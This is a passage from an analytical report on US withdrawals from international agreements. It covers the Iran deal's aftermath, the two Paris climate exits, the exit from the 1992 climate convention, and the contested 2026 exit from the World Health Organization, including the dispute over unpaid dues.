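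The wars also had causes outside the nuclear dispute. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in 2024 it destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Both changes made it less dangerous to attack Iran. Israel had opposed any Iranian enrichment, even at the level the deal permitted. Trump chose to use force in June 2025 and February 2026, when negotiation was still possible.

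The US exit directly caused Iran's first breaches in 2019, and without it Iran would probably not have built up its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The exit explains less about the wars, which depended on later decisions in Tehran, Jerusalem and Washington. The argument about the deal's expiry dates is sound, but it applies mostly to the 2030s. Had the deal held, Iran could have added centrifuges from 2026, but it would have started from a small stockpile of low-enriched uranium that inspectors could measure.

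It is harder to tell how much the US withdrawal damaged trust, because Khamenei had doubted American promises long before 2018 and had listed those he considered broken since 1979. But he had let Rouhani test whether such promises could be trusted, and Tabaar describes how the result discredited the Iranians who had argued for a deal. By October 2025, surveys and elite commentary showed growing support in Iran for building a bomb. Tabaar attributes this to both the failed deal and the twelve days of bombing that June, and says it is unclear how long the change will last.

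## The Paris climate agreement: exit, return and second exit, 2017–2026

Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. When he abandoned the Iran deal almost a year later, he could do so at once, but the Paris agreement's withdrawal clause kept the United States in until November 4, 2020. The United States rejoined under Joe Biden in early 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. Trump has since given notice to leave the 1992 treaty on which the Paris agreement rests, which could make it harder for a later president to return.

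### What Paris requires

Nearly 200 countries adopted the agreement in December 2015. Its goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C, but it sets no emissions limit for any country. Under Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* (2015), each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" a target of its own choosing, known as a nationally determined contribution. Each party must submit a new target every five years and report regularly on its emissions and progress, but it does not have to meet the target and faces no penalty for missing it.

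*The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) describes the agreement as a treaty under international law in which only some provisions create legal duties. According to Lawfare's *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, American negotiators insisted that the national targets should not be binding. On the last day of the conference, they noticed a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and would not accept the text until the French hosts changed "shall" to "should."

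The Paris negotiators were thinking of the US Senate. In 1992 it had approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the first global climate treaty, without opposition. The convention committed countries to cooperate, report their emissions and meet every year, but it set no binding limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010), George H. W. Bush's administration promised during the Senate's hearings to submit any later protocol with binding emissions targets to the Senate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 contained such targets, for developed countries only. Bill Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

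In 2015 Obama had no more hope of a two-thirds Senate vote for a climate treaty than for the Iran deal. Werksman says in the *Maryland Journal of International Law* that the Obama administration therefore sought an agreement that the executive branch could join on its own authority. The French foreign minister, who was to chair the Paris conference, said in June 2015 that the deal had to avoid a vote in Congress.

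A month earlier, Bodansky (2015), in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, had written that a president would be on "relatively firm legal ground" in joining a new agreement alone if it was mainly procedural, could be carried out under existing US law, and elaborated the 1992 convention. Paris fit all these conditions fairly well. Obama's first target was to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and the Clean Air Act plausibly gave him enough authority to pursue it. He joined by executive agreement in September 2016.

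Critics said Barack Obama had evaded the Senate. Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, told the House Science Committee that the agreement had all the hallmarks of a treaty. He also argued that its "targets and timetables" broke a 1992 promise to submit any such agreement to the Senate. In *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, points out that Ronald Reagan took the main treaty on protecting the ozone layer to the Senate. It argues that a plan to transform the world's energy systems needed the same broad consent.

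Whether Obama kept the promise depends on whether it covered all targets or only binding ones. If it covered only binding targets, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, he kept it. But the critics were right that his approach had a weakness, because he avoided the Senate by accepting an agreement with few binding duties, which a successor could leave on the same presidential authority.

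### Trump's reasons in 2017

In his speech on June 1, Trump said the agreement "disadvantages the United States to the exclusive benefit of other countries" (quoted in E&E News). A week earlier, Heritage analysts Loris and Schaefer (2017) had estimated in *Withdraw from Paris by Withdrawing from the U.N. Framework Convention* that the climate policies behind Obama's target would cost the American economy more than $2.5 trillion by 2035. They wrote that the agreement would avert only 0.2°C of warming by 2100, a figure from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. India had promised only to emit less for each unit of economic output, so its total emissions could keep rising.

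Advocates of withdrawal also thought it risky to stay in the agreement while ignoring it. Environmental groups could cite American membership in lawsuits against Trump's plans to repeal Obama's regulations, a risk the White House counsel, Don McGahn, had reportedly raised. Other governments would criticize Trump's energy policy whether he stayed or left, so in their view he might as well leave openly.

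The 0.2°C figure measured only what Paris added to pledges that countries had already made at earlier conferences, so it understated what the pledges would achieve together. The cost estimate was for domestic regulations, which Trump could repeal without leaving the agreement. European officials had also assured his administration that it could lower the American target and stay in. The argument about lawsuits was more relevant to whether to leave, but even the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had concluded in a leaked memo that such a suit would be very hard to win. The agreement required so little that leaving it gave Trump little additional freedom. Its main burden was political, since each new American target was supposed to be more ambitious than the last.

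### Three years plus one

Article 28 lets a party give notice of withdrawal once it has been bound by the agreement for three years. The exit takes effect one year after the depositary, the UN secretary-general, receives the notice. The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before Trump was first elected. His administration gave notice on November 4, 2019, the first day it could, and the United States left on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost to Biden.

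The agreement's three-year lock-in period and one-year notice period together last as long as a presidential term. Trump could complete the first exit before his term ended only because the agreement had entered into force eleven weeks before he took office. If the lock-in period had been three months longer, the exit could not have taken effect before Biden's inauguration, and Biden could have canceled the notice.

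Trump could have left faster by withdrawing from the 1992 convention, because Article 28 also says that a party leaving the convention "shall be considered as also having withdrawn from this Agreement." The convention has a similar withdrawal clause, but its lock-in period had ended in the 1990s. If Trump had given notice in June 2017, the United States would have been out of both by June 2018. Loris and Schaefer recommended this route. George David Banks, who led international climate work in the White House at the time, told E&E News that officials considered it on the morning of the speech but rejected it. CEI's *The Constitutional Cure for the Paris Agreement* warned that the slower route would let the next president "put us right back in 2021."

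Biden formally accepted the Paris agreement on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. New members have to wait thirty days, so the United States became a party again on February 19, after 107 days outside. In April he set a new target of cutting emissions by 50 to 52 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. He did not ask Congress to approve the return or the target.

When Biden rejoined, a new lock-in period began, because Article 28 counts the three years separately for each party. It ended in February 2024, eleven months before Trump took office again, so this time he had to wait only for the notice period:

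| | First exit | Second exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement takes effect for the United States | November 4, 2016 | February 19, 2021 |
| Trump takes office | January 20, 2017 | January 20, 2025 |
| Lock-in period ends | November 4, 2019 | February 19, 2024 |
| United States gives notice | November 4, 2019 | January 27, 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | November 4, 2020 | January 27, 2026 |

Obama joined the agreement in his last months in office, so nearly all of the three-year lock-in period fell in his successor's term. Biden rejoined on his first day, so the period expired during his own term. If a future president rejoins soon after taking office, the period will again expire before the next inauguration and will not bind the next president.

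Even the long delay before the exit in Trump's first term preserved very little American climate policy. Trump said in the 2017 speech that the United States would "cease all implementation" of the agreement, including the American target, and he could do so before the exit took effect. But the delay kept American diplomats in the talks. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith recall in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the first Trump administration stayed in the 1992 convention and took part constructively in its meetings.

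On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered his UN ambassador to give notice of withdrawal immediately and declared that the United States would treat the exit as effective at once. In its notice as depositary, *United States of America* (2025), the United Nations applied Article 28 and set the exit date one year after notification. Before that date, the United States sent no delegation to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil.

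When the exit took effect, a White House spokeswoman said the agreement had "undermined American values and priorities," wasted taxpayers' money and held back economic growth (Schonhardt 2026, *So long, Paris*). Officials also argued that worries about climate change were overblown and limited Americans' access to cheap energy, which they said was needed in part to power the AI boom (CFR, *The United States Exits Paris Agreement*). The only other countries outside the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never joined.

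### Leaving the 1992 convention

In February 2025 Trump ordered the State Department to review every treaty and international organization to which the United States belonged. After the review, he issued a memorandum on January 7, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). In it he told agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. Most were organizations or programs, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the UN Population Fund and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The list also included the 1992 climate convention.

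For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law." Some of these bodies, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices of the UN itself, so a member state cannot resign from them separately. The wording left it unclear whether Trump would formally leave the climate convention or just stop participating in it or funding it. He gave formal notice on February 27, 2026, and the United Nations (2026) recorded that the exit will take effect on February 27, 2027. The United States will be the first country to leave the convention. Until then it remains a party and may cancel its notice.

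The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) complained that many of these bodies promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" and that they had cost taxpayers billions of dollars for little return. Some supporters of the withdrawal had more specific objections to the convention. Mandy Gunasekara, a former chief of staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told E&E News that it permanently classified China as a developing country, which spared China the stricter expectations placed on the United States. Banks, who had wanted Trump to stay in Paris in 2017, called the convention "a joke" in Scientific American's *Why Trump's Abrupt Exit from Pivotal Climate Treaty Matters* and complained that it kept climate policy apart from the energy and economic officials who have the most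 influence over emissions.

Another purpose was to make the exit last. Gunasekara helped write Project 2025, a set of conservative plans for the next Republican president that recommended leaving both the Paris agreement and the climate convention. In March 2024 she described leaving the convention as "a more permanent response." CEI hoped leaving would make Trump's repeal of climate regulations more durable.

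Leaving the convention makes it harder to return to the Paris agreement. Under Article 20, only parties to the convention may join the agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. The convention was also part of the legal basis on which Obama and Biden joined Paris without a Senate vote. If rejoining the convention requires a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, the president will need the support of 67 senators to return to Paris.

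### Does the Senate's consent of 1992 still count?

Under international law, the United States could rejoin quickly. The convention takes effect for a new member after 90 days, and the Paris agreement after another 30. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, calculate that a president who takes office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within 120 days. There is disagreement over who in Washington would have to approve the return.

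Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that the Senate's original consent usually remains valid after a president leaves a treaty, so a successor can rely on it to rejoin. The 1992 resolution had no expiry date, and as Nevitt and Patel note, it does not limit the United States to a single uninterrupted membership. Galbraith told reporters that if the consent lapsed on exit, a president would have the power "to forever cancel the act of the Senate."

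Supporters of this view also cite precedents. The United States joined the International Labour Organization in 1934, left in 1977 and returned in 1980 without a new vote in Congress. The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway cites this example and a similar one involving UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). She sees a "very strong case" that a president could rejoin the convention in the same way. But the United States first joined the labor organization under an act of Congress, not through a two-thirds vote of the Senate. According to Brookings' *Congress’s control over treaties*, no president has ever rejoined a Senate-approved treaty.

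Curtis Bradley, who has written a history of how presidents came to withdraw from treaties on their own, thinks the United States would need a new Senate vote to rejoin the UN climate convention. On this view, the Senate's consent in 1992 covered only one ratification, which the withdrawal undoes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute adds that the senators of 1992 knew little about what climate policy would cost and that today's Senate would decide differently. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that there is "no way back now" and also believes that rejoining would require Senate approval.

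Galbraith's argument seems somewhat stronger, at least for anyone who accepts that Trump could withdraw on his own. CEI's defense of the Senate's role is hard to reconcile with an exit on which the Senate had no vote. But no court has ruled on the question. If the Senate's earlier consent is no longer valid, Biniaz and Galbraith suggest that a president could ask the Senate again, ask both houses of Congress to approve the return, or possibly rejoin on the president's own constitutional authority.

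Republicans in Congress have tried to close these routes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced the No Climate Treaties Act in the week the second Paris exit took effect. The bill would require a two-thirds Senate vote to join or rejoin any international climate agreement, and would bar federal spending to carry out any agreement that lacked that vote. Such a law would probably override the 1992 consent, but the bill had little chance in the Senate even before the Democrats won the midterm elections in November.

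The new Congress will meet in January 2027, about eight weeks before the exit from the convention takes effect. It could pass a law forbidding the exit, as an earlier Congress did for NATO. But Trump could veto it, and the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities in both houses they would need to override him.

### A lawsuit that has not come

Before Trump returned to office, Harold Koh, the former State Department lawyer who argues that Congress should share in decisions to withdraw, predicted that an exit from the convention would face a lawsuit "the second they did that" (Climate Home News, *Legal experts say Trump could quit Paris pact*). The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the exit illegal on the day of the memorandum, in *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty*. It told Reuters that it was considering suing. Eleven months later,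 nobody appears to have sued over the exit.

A lawsuit against the exit would be difficult to win. A state such as California could point to the cost of floods, but it would struggle to show that the exit had caused the damage, because the convention does not oblige the United States to cut emissions by any amount. Climate change also harms everyone, which makes it hard for one plaintiff to claim a particular injury, as Koh acknowledged in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026). Bradley expects that even a plaintiff with a right to sue would lose, because judges would either call the matter a political question or side with Trump.

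The legal obstacles to challenging a withdrawal would also help a president who wanted to rejoin. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, observed in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* that if courts call leaving a political question, they might say the same of rejoining. The UN would accept the president's signature without checking whether the Senate had approved. A president who relied on the Senate's 1992 consent would therefore probably succeed, but opponents could call the membership unlawful and the next president could end it with a year's notice.

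### How other governments responded

No other country followed the United States out in Trump's first term. On the day he announced the withdrawal in 2017, France, Germany and Italy said the agreement could not be renegotiated, and China promised to keep its own commitments. Nicaragua and Syria, which had stayed out, joined later that year. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the European Commission announced in February 2018 that the European Union would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified Paris.

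That threat had little force by the second exit. In July 2025, six months after Trump gave notice, the European Union agreed to a trade framework with him that included large purchases of American oil and gas. Although the framework was not a formal trade agreement, it shows that the EU was still willing to make trade deals with the United States despite its decision to leave Paris.

The first reactions in January 2025 were much like those of 2017. China's foreign ministry expressed concern, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe would stay the course. Argentina's government, which had withdrawn its negotiators from the 2024 climate conference, also considered leaving. It was still a party when the American exit took effect, and no other country appears to have left since. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, noted in UN Climate Change's *Step back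 from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that 194 countries at the 2025 conference in Brazil had declared that the agreement was working. He called the exit from the convention "a colossal own goal" but said the doors remained open for the United States to return.

Some American states and cities kept working toward the Paris goals without the federal government. On the day of the 2017 speech, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance to pursue them, and other states joined later. States cannot become parties to the agreement or submit national targets, but they can regulate their own power plants and buildings. State and local leaders also planned to attend the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, which the federal government again skipped.

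A 19-member delegation from Congress also planned to attend the UN climate talks in Turkey. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat in the delegation, said the midterm results would affect how other countries received the delegation, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). But he warned against being naive, given that the US had left the Paris agreement twice and failed to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

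The Antalya conference ended on November 22, two days late, without its main political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft because it lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuel use or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union more directly in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), writing that the bloc threatened to walk out over the fossil fuel wording while many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its weak promises on finance. Countries did adopt narrower decisions, and about 80 signed a separate pledge to get 35 percent of their final energy use from electricity by 2035.

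It is hard to say how much the American absence contributed to the deadlock in Antalya. Biniaz had warned in January that the United States had often brokered compromises and that agreement might be harder without it, and the deadlock is consistent with that. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had expected better results without Trump's negotiators, who "would have only messed things up." But governments had argued over fossil fuels and climate finance for years while the United States was taking part, and an American delegation under Trump would hardly have helped the Europeans get the wording they wanted.

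The United States has also obstructed climate talks in an organization it has not left. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported an International Maritime Organization plan to cut shipping emissions. Governments then postponed the plan.

### What leaving changed, and what domestic policy changed

Having left the Paris agreement, the United States no longer has to set targets or report on its progress. It must still report its emissions under the 1992 convention until February 2027, but it did not submit the required data in 2025, as *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) notes. Outside researchers can estimate American carbon dioxide emissions from fuel quite closely, as long as the government keeps publishing detailed energy statistics. Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute,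 told Carbon Brief that emissions from farming and land use, and of other greenhouse gases, are much harder to estimate.

American climate finance stopped well before either exit took effect. Obama pledged $3 billion in 2014 to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to warming, but paid only $1 billion before leaving office. Trump refused to pay the rest, although the United States was still a party to Paris until late 2020. In his second term he canceled $4 billion in pledges to the fund, and in January 2026 the Treasury announced that the United States would leave it. The United States had normally paid about 22 percent of the core budget of the UN climate convention's secretariat. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and other donors have promised to cover the shortfall. Neither Paris nor the convention requires a country to give money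 to a particular fund, so staying in would not have forced Trump to pay.

American emissions depend mostly on domestic laws and regulations, which the government can change whether or not it belongs to the Paris agreement. Biden's Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidized clean energy, was supposed to bring emissions about 40 percent below 2005 levels by 2030, compared with 30 percent under earlier policies. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. The EPA has also repealed most limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, and environmental groups have sued over the repeal (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). Two research groups estimate that Trump's policies could significantly slow the fall in American emissions by 2030, according to CFR.

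In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding," the official conclusion that greenhouse gases harm public health. The agency had relied on it to regulate emissions from cars and, later, other sources. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in a Washington appeals court, Terra Daily reported. CEI argues that if the courts uphold the repeal, a future administration would have to adopt and defend a new finding before it could make credible promises under Paris. That could take years, while rejoining the two agreements might take 120 days.

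## The World Health Organization: a cancelled exit and a completed one, 2020–2026

The Trump administration declared on January 22, 2026, that the United States had left the World Health Organization (WHO), five days before the country's second exit from the Paris agreement took effect. WHO, the UN agency that coordinates the response to epidemics and sets international health standards, still counts the United States among its 194 members. Trump had first tried to leave in 2020, but he lost the election before the notice period ended. Both times he used a right to withdraw that Congress reserved in 1948 and that no other member has. Congress made that right conditional on the United States paying its dues, which it has not done.

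### A right that only the United States has

The governments that drafted the WHO constitution in 1946 deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. They wanted every country to belong, because diseases spread across borders. *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (Bosi, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed only one ground for leaving, a constitutional amendment that a member could not accept. That history makes it hard for a member to claim an implied right to withdraw under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

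Congress would not let the United States join on those terms. It authorized membership through a joint resolution, which, like an ordinary statute, needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The resolution of June 14, 1948, whose text WHO reprinted in *Assessed contributions* (2025), reserved the country's right to leave on one year's notice, provided that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year."

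Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* traces the history of this wording. The first Senate draft required only 90 days' notice. At a hearing in July 1947, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the United States would pay for the year in which it left "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements."

President Truman accepted the constitution "subject to" the resolution. The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, unanimously recognized his acceptance as valid. The other members thereby agreed to both the special right and its proviso, so the proviso matters under international law as well as American law.

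In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union and six allied members announced that they were leaving WHO, whose constitution had no withdrawal clause. WHO refused to accept the withdrawals and treated the seven as inactive members. Soviet policy changed after Stalin died in 1953, and by 1956 all seven had returned. They did not have to reapply, and they paid only 5 percent of the dues they had missed, according to Think Global Health.

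### The notice of July 2020

Trump suspended American funding for WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic and protecting China. On July 6 his administration gave notice of withdrawal to the UN secretary-general, the depositary of the WHO constitution. The exit was due to take effect a year later.

Trump lost the November election, and Joe Biden retracted the notice on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, more than five months before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States was still a member, so Biden did not need to rejoin or ask Congress for anything.

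The length of the notice period decided the outcome. Under the 90-day period in the first Senate draft, the exit would have taken effect in early October 2020, before the election. Even the six months required by the ABM and INF treaties would have ended two weeks before Biden's inauguration. Under the one-year requirement, Trump would have had to give notice by January 20, 2020, to complete the exit in that term. WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency ten days after that date, so an exit prompted by the pandemic could not have become final before the election.

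### The second notice

Trump ordered the withdrawal again on January 20, 2025, in Executive Order 14155, hours after his second inauguration. The United Nations recorded the formal notice two days later and set the exit for January 22, 2026, so this time no presidential election fell within the notice period.

The administration stopped cooperating before the one-year notice period ended. It ended all funding, recalled American staff and contractors from WHO offices and withdrew from the organization's committees and technical groups, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Trump treated the Paris agreement in much the same way in 2025.

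HHS gave the reasons for leaving in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It said WHO had been slow to declare an emergency in early 2020 and had praised China's response despite evidence that Chinese authorities were suppressing information. It also said WHO had played down the risk of people without symptoms spreading the virus, and had been slow to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. According to HHS, China later refused to provide genetic sequences from early patients and information about laboratories in Wuhan, yet WHO's report on the pandemic's origins rejected the possibility that scientists had created the virus. HHS argued that WHO had then failed to make reforms that would protect it from political pressure.

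The administration also objected to the cost. By its figures, the United States had recently paid about $111 million a year in compulsory dues and given another $570 million a year voluntarily. In its view, American taxpayers were the largest supporters of an organization that had failed in the worst health emergency of the century and had not changed enough afterward.

Two days after the exit, WHO replied that "no organization or government got everything right" but stood by its response. It said it had shared what it knew quickly and had never recommended lockdowns or mask mandates. Its members had also approved reforms, changing the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, in 2024 and adopting a new pandemic agreement in 2025. But some people who opposed the exit also criticized WHO. Peter Singer, a former adviser to its director-general, Tedros Adhanom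 Ghebreyesus, wrote that WHO's decisions on the virus's origins and transmission appeared to have damaged trust, even where the science could justify them.

The administration had a reasonable case that WHO performed badly in early 2020, but it is less clear that leaving addressed the problem. WHO could not force China to hand over data, and the United States cannot do so from outside the organization either. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said the exit "gives the U.S. less say and less warning."

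The financial complaint has a similar weakness. More than four fifths of the American money was voluntary, and Trump could have cut that part without leaving. The gap between American and Chinese dues was also narrowing. For 2025 WHO billed the United States for 22 percent of all members' dues and China for about 15 percent, but China's share was to rise to 20 percent in 2026. The UN General Assembly had approved the formula behind that increase in December 2024, before Trump returned to office.

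### Has the United States left?

The United States paid no dues for 2024 or 2025. According to its *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025), WHO cut the dues it expected for those two years from $1,148 million to $887 million because it thought the Americans were unlikely to pay. The $261 million difference matches the $260.6 million, half for each year, given in Cullinan's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (2026).

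Other published figures range from $133 million to $280 million. WHO bills its larger contributors half in dollars and half in Swiss francs, which probably explains most of the gap. The lowest figure appears to count only the dollar half, while the highest probably reflect the franc's rise against the dollar during 2025.

Half of the debt dates from before Trump's return. Biden's administration had not paid the 2024 dues when it left office, and the United States often pays UN agencies late. Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) reports that Trump's State Department refused to pay at all, saying that WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much. The administration also maintained that the 1948 terms did not make payment a condition of leaving.

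Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told the broadcaster that the United States, as a sovereign country, may withdraw whether or not it has paid.

The wording of the resolution offers the administration a better legal argument. The proviso could be a promise to pay rather than a condition of leaving, in which case the United States has left and owes WHO money. Tedros treated this as an open question in a report to members in January 2026. He also asked whether the "current fiscal year" meant the year of the notice, the year of the exit or some other period. Depending on the answer, the dues for 2024 might not matter.

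The lawyers writing in Just Security think payment is a condition of withdrawal, and they conclude that the United States has not legally withdrawn. The wording supports them, because Congress joined the proviso directly to the right to leave with the words "provided, however." The Senate chairman's 1947 explanation that withdrawing "includes an obligation to pay" fits either reading. The condition reading seems stronger overall. Even if it is wrong, the United States has broken its promise, because it paid nothing for the year of the notice or the year of the exit.

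Lawrence Gostin, a global health law specialist at Georgetown University who also directs a WHO-affiliated center, raises a different objection, based on American law. He told Fortune (2026) that the United States joined through an act of Congress and that leaving should require another.

The argument is hard to sustain in that broad form, because the 1948 resolution reserved a right to withdraw for "the United States" without requiring a further vote, and presidents have long exercised such rights on their own. A narrower version is more persuasive. When the Office of Legal Counsel argued that a president could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress, it relied on Congress having set no limits on withdrawal. Congress did set a limit for the WHO in 1948. If the proviso is a condition, Trump left on terms that Congress had not authorized, and a court might place his action near the "lowest ebb"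 of presidential power.

No court has considered the question. Gostin called the exit without payment "unlawful" but did not think anything would stop it, since nobody had sued and Congress was not trying to intervene.

### What WHO's members decided

Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, said in January 2026 that it was up to the other members to decide whether and when the withdrawal took effect. WHO's 34-member Executive Board, which was supposed to advise the World Health Assembly, discussed withdrawals on February 6 but made no recommendation on the United States. Israel was the only board member to speak about the American exit, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Israel wanted WHO to accept the exit and treat the unpaid dues as a separate dispute.

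China, which was not on the board at the time, also spoke. Its delegate said major countries should set an example and not drop WHO whenever it no longer suits them, according to Fletcher's *Argentina* (2026). China also called for clearer rules on how members join and leave.

The Assembly met in May without an American delegation for the first time in its history, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. On May 21, one of its committees approved a routine resolution on members in arrears, without anyone asking for a debate. Under the resolution, the United States will lose its vote from May 2027 if it has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. The resolution also covered nine developing countries, among them Nigeria and Panama. The Assembly did not vote on whether the United States had left.

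Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called the decision to suspend US voting rights "consequential" in Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, because an organization can suspend the vote only of a state it regards as a member. He thinks WHO has not accepted the withdrawal because the United States has not met its own terms for leaving.

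The penalty puts little pressure on a government that no longer attends, and WHO has no practical way to collect the debt. Its members avoided a confrontation by leaving the status of American membership unresolved. A standing note from WHO describes the withdrawal as "pending consideration" by its governing bodies, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* lists American membership as ended on January 22, 2026.

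This uncertainty could make it easier for a later president to return. If the United States is still a member, the president could resume participation without a new vote in Congress and negotiate over the arrears, perhaps paying only part of them as the Soviet bloc did. The debt will keep growing because WHO continues to assess American dues. If the administration had paid the $261 million, it would have had a much stronger claim to a final exit. Its refusal saved money but gave its successor a legal argument that the United States does not need to rejoin. Trump's supporters hoped that leaving the 1992 climate convention would have the opposite effect.

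### Argentina follows

On February 5, 2025, sixteen days after Trump's order, Argentina announced that it would also leave. Its government made similar complaints about WHO's handling of the pandemic and about political influence. The UN received Argentina's notice on March 17, and a year later the country's foreign minister declared the exit complete.

Argentina had a much weaker legal position than the United States because it had reserved no right to leave when it joined. It argued that general international law let it withdraw. Tedros advised members that, judging by past practice, they should not accept its withdrawal notice as effective.

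At the Assembly in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognizing Argentina's exit, while a group including Germany and Norway wanted to leave the matter open. On May 22 the members adopted a compromise in which they noted Argentina's letter and said they did not consider further action "desirable" (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*). Similarly, WHO never recognized the Soviet bloc's departure.

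The timing and the shared language suggest that Trump's decision encouraged Argentina to leave, although President Javier Milei's government had its own objections to pandemic restrictions. Israel told the Executive Board in February 2026 that it too faced "strong public voices calling for us to leave," according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. No country has left the Paris agreement in response to the American exits, and only one of the WHO's more than 190 members has followed the United States out.

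Both countries still belong to the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's regional office but has its own budget and membership. Argentina says it will stay in the organization and keep following the rules on reporting outbreaks. The United States has also stayed, but by February 2026 it owed the organization $136.5 million.

### What the exit did to WHO's budget

The United States had been WHO's largest donor, contributing $1.284 billion in 2022–23. American funding had begun to fall before Trump returned. Cullinan puts the planned American contribution for 2024–25, including voluntary money promised under Biden, at $750.9 million. Pandemic spending had inflated the 2022–23 total, so comparing WHO's present budget with that period exaggerates the effect of the exit.

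The loss was still severe, and WHO had no time to adjust. Trump's announcement immediately ended several funding agreements and cost WHO $259 million in voluntary contributions that it had not yet spent. In May 2025, even after restricting travel, freezing some purchases and not replacing many staff who retired, WHO was $317 million short of what it needed for salaries that year. The Senate chairman had said in 1947 that the payment rule would prevent this kind of disruption.

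WHO then reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, a cut of 21 percent. It halved its senior management and eliminated between 22 and 25 percent of its jobs, depending on the report. WHO had long relied on voluntary money that donors earmarked for particular projects. This money made up most of its other income, and WHO could not easily use it to cover the American share.

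The other members agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20 percent, worth about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. They had planned this before Trump returned. In 2022 they set a goal of paying for half of WHO's core budget through dues by 2031, and in 2023 they approved a first 20 percent increase. The American exit made the second increase more urgent. Tedros told the Executive Board in February 2026 that without the higher dues WHO would have been "in a far worse situation," UN News (2026) reported.

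At the 2025 Assembly, China also promised WHO $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The United States had been giving roughly $680 million a year. In WHO's draft figures, China's annual dues rose from about $88 million in 2025 to $138 million in 2026 because of the new UN formula and the general increase. China has gained influence more than it has replaced American money, and it joined the Executive Board in May 2026.

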